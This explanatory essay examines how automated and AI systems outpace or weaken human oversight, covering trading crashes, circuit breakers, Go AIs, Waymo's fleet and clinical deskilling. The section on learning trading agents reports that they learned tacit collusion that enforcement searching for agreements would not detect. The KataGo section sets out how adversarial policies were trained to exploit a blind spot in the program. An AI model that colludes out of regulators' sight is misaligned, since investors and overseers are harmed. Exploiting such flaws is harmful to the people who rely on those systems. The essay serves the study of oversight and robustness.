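Official recognition will take longer. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The delay gives mathematicians time to understand the proof, which the checkers can't do for them. Alpöge says his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the methods.

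The same approach can work outside pure mathematics. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft to prove that computer code is correct, and such a proof could let a programmer accept software from a far more capable system without reading the code. But someone must first write down exactly what the software should do, including everything it must never do. This takes a few lines for a sorting routine, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent statement for a medical treatment or a hiring decision, so people still have to judge those answers directly.

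## Financial systems that act faster than people can intervene

A reviewer who judges every case correctly still prevents nothing if her judgement comes too late. Suppose an automated system causes losses at a steady rate *r*. The loss before a person stops it is

$$L = r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

If a system loses $1,000 a minute and its supervisor needs ten minutes to stop it, the loss is $10,000. If the system runs a thousand times faster and its losses grow in proportion, the same delay costs $10 million. To keep the loss at $10,000, the supervisor would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and act within 0.6 seconds. Losses rarely grow at a steady rate in a falling market, because lower prices trigger more sales, so the last seconds of delay may cost more than the first.

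### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, produced the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies.

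An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds and avoid holding much. They soon began selling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This volume reflected little new demand, but the selling program sold faster in response to it.

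Buyers then withdrew. According to the official report, as quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. In a letter published by the SEC, CME Group, which owns the exchange, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second. The last 6 points of that fall took 5 milliseconds, far less time than a person needs to react.

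At that moment an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators agreed. Their report found that a pause gives people time to rethink and algorithms time to reset, a lesson reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010).

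Trouble in individual shares continued after the pause, partly because many trading firms had automatic pauses of their own. A firm that stops trading when prices look wrong protects itself, but if many do so at once, nobody is left to buy. Some shares sold at "stub quotes", bids as low as a penny that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. According to testimony published by the SEC, the exchanges later cancelled trades in 286 securities that had taken place at prices 60% or more away from those before the crash.

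### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million after a software update on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, in findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. To prepare for a new trading programme, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. That server still held a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the function that signalled when an order was complete, so Power Peg no longer stopped at that point.

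When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. It sent out millions of orders in their place, which produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and left Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The average loss was

$$\frac{\$460\text{ million}}{45\text{ minutes}} \approx \$10.2\text{ million per minute}$$

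At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This is a rough estimate, since the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

Every stage of human supervision failed at Knight. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The main risk monitor gave no automatic warnings, so it relied entirely on people watching it, but it did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. At its average pace, the router would have passed that limit in about a second, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order.

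Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. A hurried decision can therefore speed up the losses as well as come too late. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset limits.

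Both failures involved simple algorithms. The 2010 program followed a rule about trading volume, and Knight's router repeated an order because it was not tracking how much of the order had been filled. The failures are evidence of the effects of speed rather than intelligence. A more capable system might avoid such crude errors, or make errors that take longer to recognise.

### Why circuit breakers work

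A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far. None of the existing market-wide breakers was triggered on 6 May 2010, so the SEC quickly introduced a trial version for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes. Price bands later replaced it. These stop trades outside a set range but allow trading to continue within it. US exchanges have used the following main thresholds since 2013:

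| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Falls 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 3 | Falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Price band, large companies | 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band; five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
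| Price band, most other shares | 10% above or below that average | The same |

The first two levels of the market-wide circuit breakers do not halt trading from 3:25 p.m. onward. The price bands for individual shares are wider for very low-priced shares and, in many cases, near the close.

In the formula, a circuit breaker cuts the response time from the minutes a supervisor needs to the milliseconds a machine needs. It then gives the supervisor minutes to act while trading is stopped. The breaker is triggered by falling prices, whatever the cause, so it would also work against a trading system whose reasoning nobody understood.

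Badly chosen circuit-breaker thresholds can make a market fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, apparently because traders hurried to sell before the halt. Regulators then suspended the circuit breaker.

Circuit breakers suit share trading because a halt does little harm and exchanges can reverse some of the damage by cancelling trades. A carmaker, for example, can keep making cars while nobody trades its shares. Cancellation has limits, however, and most of Knight Capital's trades stood.

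Many other systems can't be paused safely or have their errors undone. An electricity grid must match supply to demand continuously, so operators who disconnect part of it to protect the rest cause a blackout, and they can't undo the hours without power. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. Closing a bank stops a run but also cuts customers off from their wages. Public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, usually have no operator who can halt them, and transfers are normally final. A hospital can't shut down its software for weeks to test an emergency patch, and a military commander who pauses may give an attacker time to strike again.

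Where halting and reversal are both costly, the remaining option is to reduce *r*. For example, a bank can cap automated transfers or hold large ones for a day, though this gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

### Trading systems that learn

Older trading programs carried out decisions that people had made. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how trading works, describes a shift to systems that make the decisions themselves, first through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) and now through agents built on language models.

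These systems may all make the same mistakes. Markets can set sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, provided the traders' errors are independent and mostly cancel out. Among 100 traders with independent errors of similar size, the typical error of the average is a tenth of one trader's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is about 71% of one trader's, and adding more traders barely reduces it. Traders that use the same underlying model could well have correlated errors, and could also all stop buying at once, as many firms did in 2010.

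The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of similar models and data could make markets move more closely together. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Both bodies were describing possible risks rather than events that had occurred.

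Circuit breakers would limit a crash caused by shared errors, but they would not detect automated traders that had learned to stop competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated this possibility in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed. In each period, two automated traders learn the true value of an asset and choose how much to trade. The more they trade, the closer the price moves to that value and the less they earn on each unit. Both earn more if both hold back, but either could gain in the short term by trading more.

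The traders use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimated values, *Q*, for every action in every situation, and updates one entry after each trade:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \rho \times \text{best } Q \text{ in the next situation})$$

Here α is the weight on new experience (0.01 in the main simulations) and ρ is the weight on future profits (0.95). The traders mostly choose the action with the highest *Q* but sometimes try a random one, less and less often as they learn. They can't communicate and aren't programmed to cooperate.

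They still learned to hold back. In a market with little random trading, their profits averaged about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level of a perfect cartel. This was about 10% more than the competitive profit, and it came mostly at the expense of investors who did not respond to news about the asset's value. Prices also became less informative.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which this happens. One occurs in markets with little random trading, where each trader can tell from prices whether the other has held back. When the researchers forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a single period, it gained at first, but in the next period both traded aggressively and lost money. This works like a punishment for breaking an agreement, although the traders had not made one. When the researchers removed the previous price from the traders' memory,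 the extra profit disappeared.

In noisier markets there was no punishment, but a learning error had the same effect. If a trader trades heavily and suffers a large loss through bad luck, it gives that action a low value and rarely tries it again, so it does not correct its underestimate. If it makes a large profit through good luck, it repeats the action and soon corrects its overestimate. Luck affects the results of heavy trading more, so both traders end up avoiding it. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". It means traders can harm competition without being especially capable.

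### Why competition law may not apply

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but firms that independently arrive at similar behaviour generally don't break it. Dou and colleagues point out that enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and their traders had neither. The time to notice in the formula could be indefinite, because an investigator who searched the firms' messages would find no evidence of an agreement.

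A single firm could also raise profits across a market without any agreement with its competitors. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes "adversarial collusion", in which one participant exploits regularities in its competitors' pricing algorithms in a way that benefits them all. The competitors then have little reason to complain. Regulators might find it easier to deal with another case in the paper, where firms obtain the same pretrained algorithm from an outside supplier, since there would at least be contracts to examine.

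Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, questions how there can be "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, without any agreement or intent. The objection to this label is fair, and it matters in court, where punishing a firm for trading cautiously would be hard to justify. But it doesn't affect the finding that other investors lose money.

Regulators could instead judge trading systems by their results, but they would need to know how much profit a competitive market would have produced. The researchers could calculate this because they had set the asset's true value, but nobody knows that value in a real market. Removing past prices from a system's memory is hardly practical either, since real traders need them for many legitimate purposes.

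### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Real markets have many more participants than the main simulations, and firms keep changing their strategies. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) discusses a model in which prices become fully competitive with as few as five competitors. In Dou and colleagues' low-noise simulations, collusion also weakened as the number of traders rose from four to nine.

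The traders also learned slowly, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. If each period lasted a millisecond, that would be between about five and a half hours and eight and a half years of trading. A real market would probably change long before the slower traders finished learning.

Slow learning may be less of an obstacle to collusion than it seems, because hedge funds often train such systems in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Newer methods also appear to learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites 2026 work by Frick in which newer methods reached prices above the competitive level with much less training than Q-learning. Earlier results were mixed. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) covers one experiment in which a more advanced form of Q-learning did not collude at all, and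 another in which it colluded sooner but earned less. Most of this research concerns firms that set prices for goods and can easily see a competitor's price. In a financial market, a trader has to infer its competitors' actions from a price that many other people's trades also affect.

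## High average performance with severe failures

An AI system can outperform people on average and still fail badly in situations that rarely arise on their own. If an opponent can create such a situation, or if thousands of copies of the system encounter it at the same time, average performance is a poor guide to the harm.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in Seoul, but only with a two-stone head start. He could not say with confidence that he would win consistently with that head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

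*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that beat the Go AI KataGo without playing good Go. The program was an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to find and exploit the weaknesses of one particular system. It began with random play and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker using this method needs to be able to run KataGo but doesn't need access to the network's weights.

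The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo with lookahead switched off, and was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this method with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which found a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

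More lookahead made KataGo harder to beat in this way, but did not make it safe:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no lookahead) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

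The adversary loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### Why ordinary play had not exposed the flaw

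Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggests that the network encounters too few rings of this kind when it plays itself to learn how they work. He thinks that what it learns from the many ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well enough.

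Self-play training probably makes this worse, because both sides have the same flaw. If one misjudges a ring, the other is unlikely to exploit the mistake, so the network gets no signal to correct it. Human opponents also had little reason to try the strategy, since it loses to players without the flaw.

### How far the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo began training on ring positions, with 0.08% of its practice games starting from them. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games in one test against the retrained program. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

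Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- More training on ring positions: a new adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's strongest network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- An arms race: over nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained a defender and an attacker. The last defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of games to the last one at 65,536 positions.
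- A different kind of network: they replaced KataGo's usual design with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It lost 78% of games at the same level of lookahead.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training against any fixed attack also took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Finding those attacks is difficult, since the attacker's side of the arms race took 18 times as much computation as the defender's.

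KataGo itself has since adopted transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published an adversarial test of them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In some respects, though, such programs should be easy to defend, because they are far stronger than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. A system that reads free text or camera images gives an attacker many more options.

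### When every copy fails together

People have used ring attacks to beat several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Copies of a single system share all their flaws, and these wins show that separately built systems can share a flaw too.

Suppose a thousand human operators each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of one another. On average, one fails per day. Now suppose a thousand copies of a program replace them, and the program has a single flaw, triggered by conditions that occur on 0.1% of days. The average is still one failure per day, but all the copies fail on the same days.

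| | Independent operators | Copies with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day without failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of daily failures | 1 | 32 |

Real systems usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For *n* operators that each fail with probability *p*, and whose failures have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is

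$$\sigma^2 = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

This gives the first column when *ρ* = 0 and the second when *ρ* = 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 3.3, because a thousand operators form so many pairs that can fail together.

A good record is also less reassuring when AI systems fail together. A regulator who watched the thousand copies for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures (0.999³⁶⁵), and might conclude that the copies were far safer than people.

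Insurance relies on failures being mostly independent. If each failure costs $10,000, an insurer in this example can break even by charging each operator $10 a day. Reserves of $100,000 would cover almost any day's claims if the operators failed independently. But if they were identical copies, a flaw would make them all fail together and the insurer would need $10 million at once. If that happened on day 100, premiums would have brought in only $1 million. Insurers can protect themselves by capping payouts or buying their own insurance, as they do for earthquakes, but first they have to recognise that the risk is shared.

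Human drivers are licensed individually, so an examiner or a court can keep a bad driver off the road with hardly any effect on traffic. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, regulators revoked the company's permit, which stopped its whole fleet. Such a decision is harder to make once a city depends on the fleet.

Emergency services also plan for a limited number of simultaneous calls. A city with ten recovery trucks can handle one breakdown a day, but not a thousand in one afternoon.

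### What an average score leaves out

A certificate based on a test score usually rests on average error, which can be written as

$$\text{average error} = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how often situation *x* occurs in the test, and *e*(*x*) is the chance that the system gets it wrong. If a situation is rare enough, the system can fail in it every time without noticeably changing the total. An attacker can choose a situation where *e*(*x*) is high, however rare it is in the test, as the Go adversary did. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects the same problem in war, where a military AI that outperformed people on average could still have blind spots that enemies could find.

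Changed conditions alter the input distribution *p*(*x*) even without an attacker. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. The figure was 93% on new images from the same two systems and about 82% on images from a third.

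Part of the explanation is that about 34% of the X-rays from one of the original hospital systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from, and could use that to predict pneumonia. A rule based only on the image's source would have scored 86% on the original test. The source was no help at the third hospital system, where it was the same for every image. The original test could not reveal this problem because its images came from the same systems as the training images.

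### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the strongest counterexample. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven enough miles in real traffic without anyone at the wheel to be compared directly with human drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than a human benchmark, and in 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The benchmark was based on police-reported crashes, adjusted for road type, vehicle type and unreported crashes. The second study (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They were also in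 85% fewer crashes of any type with a suspected serious injury or worse, but the interval was wider (39% to 99%) because such crashes are much rarer.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in the same areas, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Waymo's involvement in the research justifies some caution, but claims and police reports are different kinds of record, and a large error would have to affect both. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer common injuries than human drivers on the roads where they operate.

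The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the 56.7 million miles in the larger study. If no deaths occur in *N* miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/*N*. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, the upper bound would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human average.

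A fleet would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death, or about 365 million with one, to show that its death rate is below the national rate of 1.3 per 100 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026 and has presumably driven much further since, so an answer may come soon. But the national rate includes rural roads and motorways. If human drivers cause fewer deaths per mile on the city streets where Waymo mostly operates, the fleet would need more miles to show that it does better.

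These calculations also treat each mile as an independent trial, which is doubtful for cars that run the same software. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. Cars sat at intersections, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

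Waymo's remote staff could presumably handle requests that arrived independently, but could not keep up when one event affected the whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules to ensure backup remote staff for such emergencies. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that holiday traffic later put some of Waymo's cars out of action on 4 July 2026.

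Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can repair every car, while nobody can correct a bad habit in all human drivers at once. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after some of its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. But somebody has to notice a failure before it can be repaired, and Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

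A fleet that occasionally fails all at once may still be much safer than human drivers. In 2018, 36,560 people died on US roads. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80%, the same reduction the first Waymo study found for reported injuries, they would save about 29,000 lives a year. Shared failures would have to kill that many people every year to cancel the benefit, and a car stalled in a blackout does far less harm than that. It is reasonable to want such cars on the road while requiring their operators to prepare for a fleet-wide failure, since even hundreds of millions of ordinary miles may not include one.

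## Lost human skill and legal pressure to rely on the machine

An organisation that plans for its AI systems to fail usually expects people to take over, so it needs people who can still do the work. Deskilling, the loss of a human ability through relying on a machine, can weaken this fallback without anyone noticing. When a system does a job better than the staff and they hand most of it over, they practise less and get worse at it. Each hour without the system then does more damage, which gives the organisation another reason never to switch it off.

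Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a month, and its AI system misreads 2% of them while its radiologists would misread 3%. A month without the system would cause 100 extra errors. If the radiologists' error rate rises to 5% after years of relying on the system, a month without it would cause 300 extra errors, even though the system is no better than before.

### What automation leaves to people

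The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this cycle in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over in abnormal conditions. Operators therefore take control when the process is hardest to manage, and they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

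When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot in both directions, and they find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own correction. Bainbridge argued that years of monitoring an automated process can make an experienced operator perform like an inexperienced one, because physical skills fade without use.

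Training can't solve all of this, because operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation. Watching the system is a poor substitute, since even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

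Bainbridge also reported a concern about the next generation of plant operators. The supervisors of automated plants in her time were former manual operators who still had their old skills, but their successors would never have run a plant by hand. Like those first supervisors, most doctors who now supervise AI systems trained without AI.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its final report, published in July 2012, the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) found that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, which made the autopilot disconnect. Two co-pilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested.

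The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the aircraft could still fly normally. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

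According to the BEA, the co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Ordinary flights gave them little chance to learn, because airlines normally use the autopilot at that height. The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely, though the co-pilots seem to have lacked this skill from the start rather than lost it. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured airspeed became very low, because the computer treated the reading as invalid. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could set the warning off again.

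### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known clinical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a system for spotting growths in late 2021. The system was then on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

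| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that the results surprised him, and he suspected over-reliance on AI.

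The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

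The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. Detection with AI was about 3 points lower than before, although chance could explain the difference. If AI had only harmed the doctors' unaided work, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. Either the system barely made up for the lost skill, or something else lowered detection whether or not AI was on.

Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to a machine's support become less motivated and less focused without it. Osmani questioned whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits. A change of habit could still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than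 a lost skill. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, per colonoscopy as before.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study. A later trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same effect. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

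| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically clear change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any deskilling might fade once the AI is gone. That would be less reassuring for a hospital whose system fails for an afternoon than for one that removes it permanently.

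The trial doesn't rule out a real loss of skill, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though doctors' skills can change for many other reasons over that long. Deskilling among experienced doctors is plausible, but the evidence for it is still limited.

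### Learning with an assistant

People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant could write complete solutions to both. All of them then took a quiz without AI. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the average score was 50% in the group that had used AI and 67% in the group that had not.

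The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from doing so. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

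| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
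| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect keener learners rather than better methods. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later. The comparison between the two main groups is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. Tamkin's employer, Anthropic, sells coding assistants and published the results itself, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain such an unflattering finding.

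AI does not always hinder learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The type of help may explain the difference. A colonoscopy system marks a spot on the screen that the trainee must still examine and identify, whereas the coding assistant could do the whole task.

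### How negligence law could require AI

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that once a system is demonstrably better than doctors at a type of diagnosis, American malpractice law will push hospitals to use it. A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would do, and that standard changes with technology.

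The classic case concerns the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, which lost a barge it was towing in a storm in 1928. The tug had no working radio that could have received storm warnings. Few such boats carried one, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled that the owners were negligent anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. He later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

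$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose an AI reading costs $10 per scan and prevents one missed cancer in every 2,000 scans, with an average harm of $400,000. The expected benefit is $200 per scan, so a hospital that refused to pay the $10 would be hard to defend.

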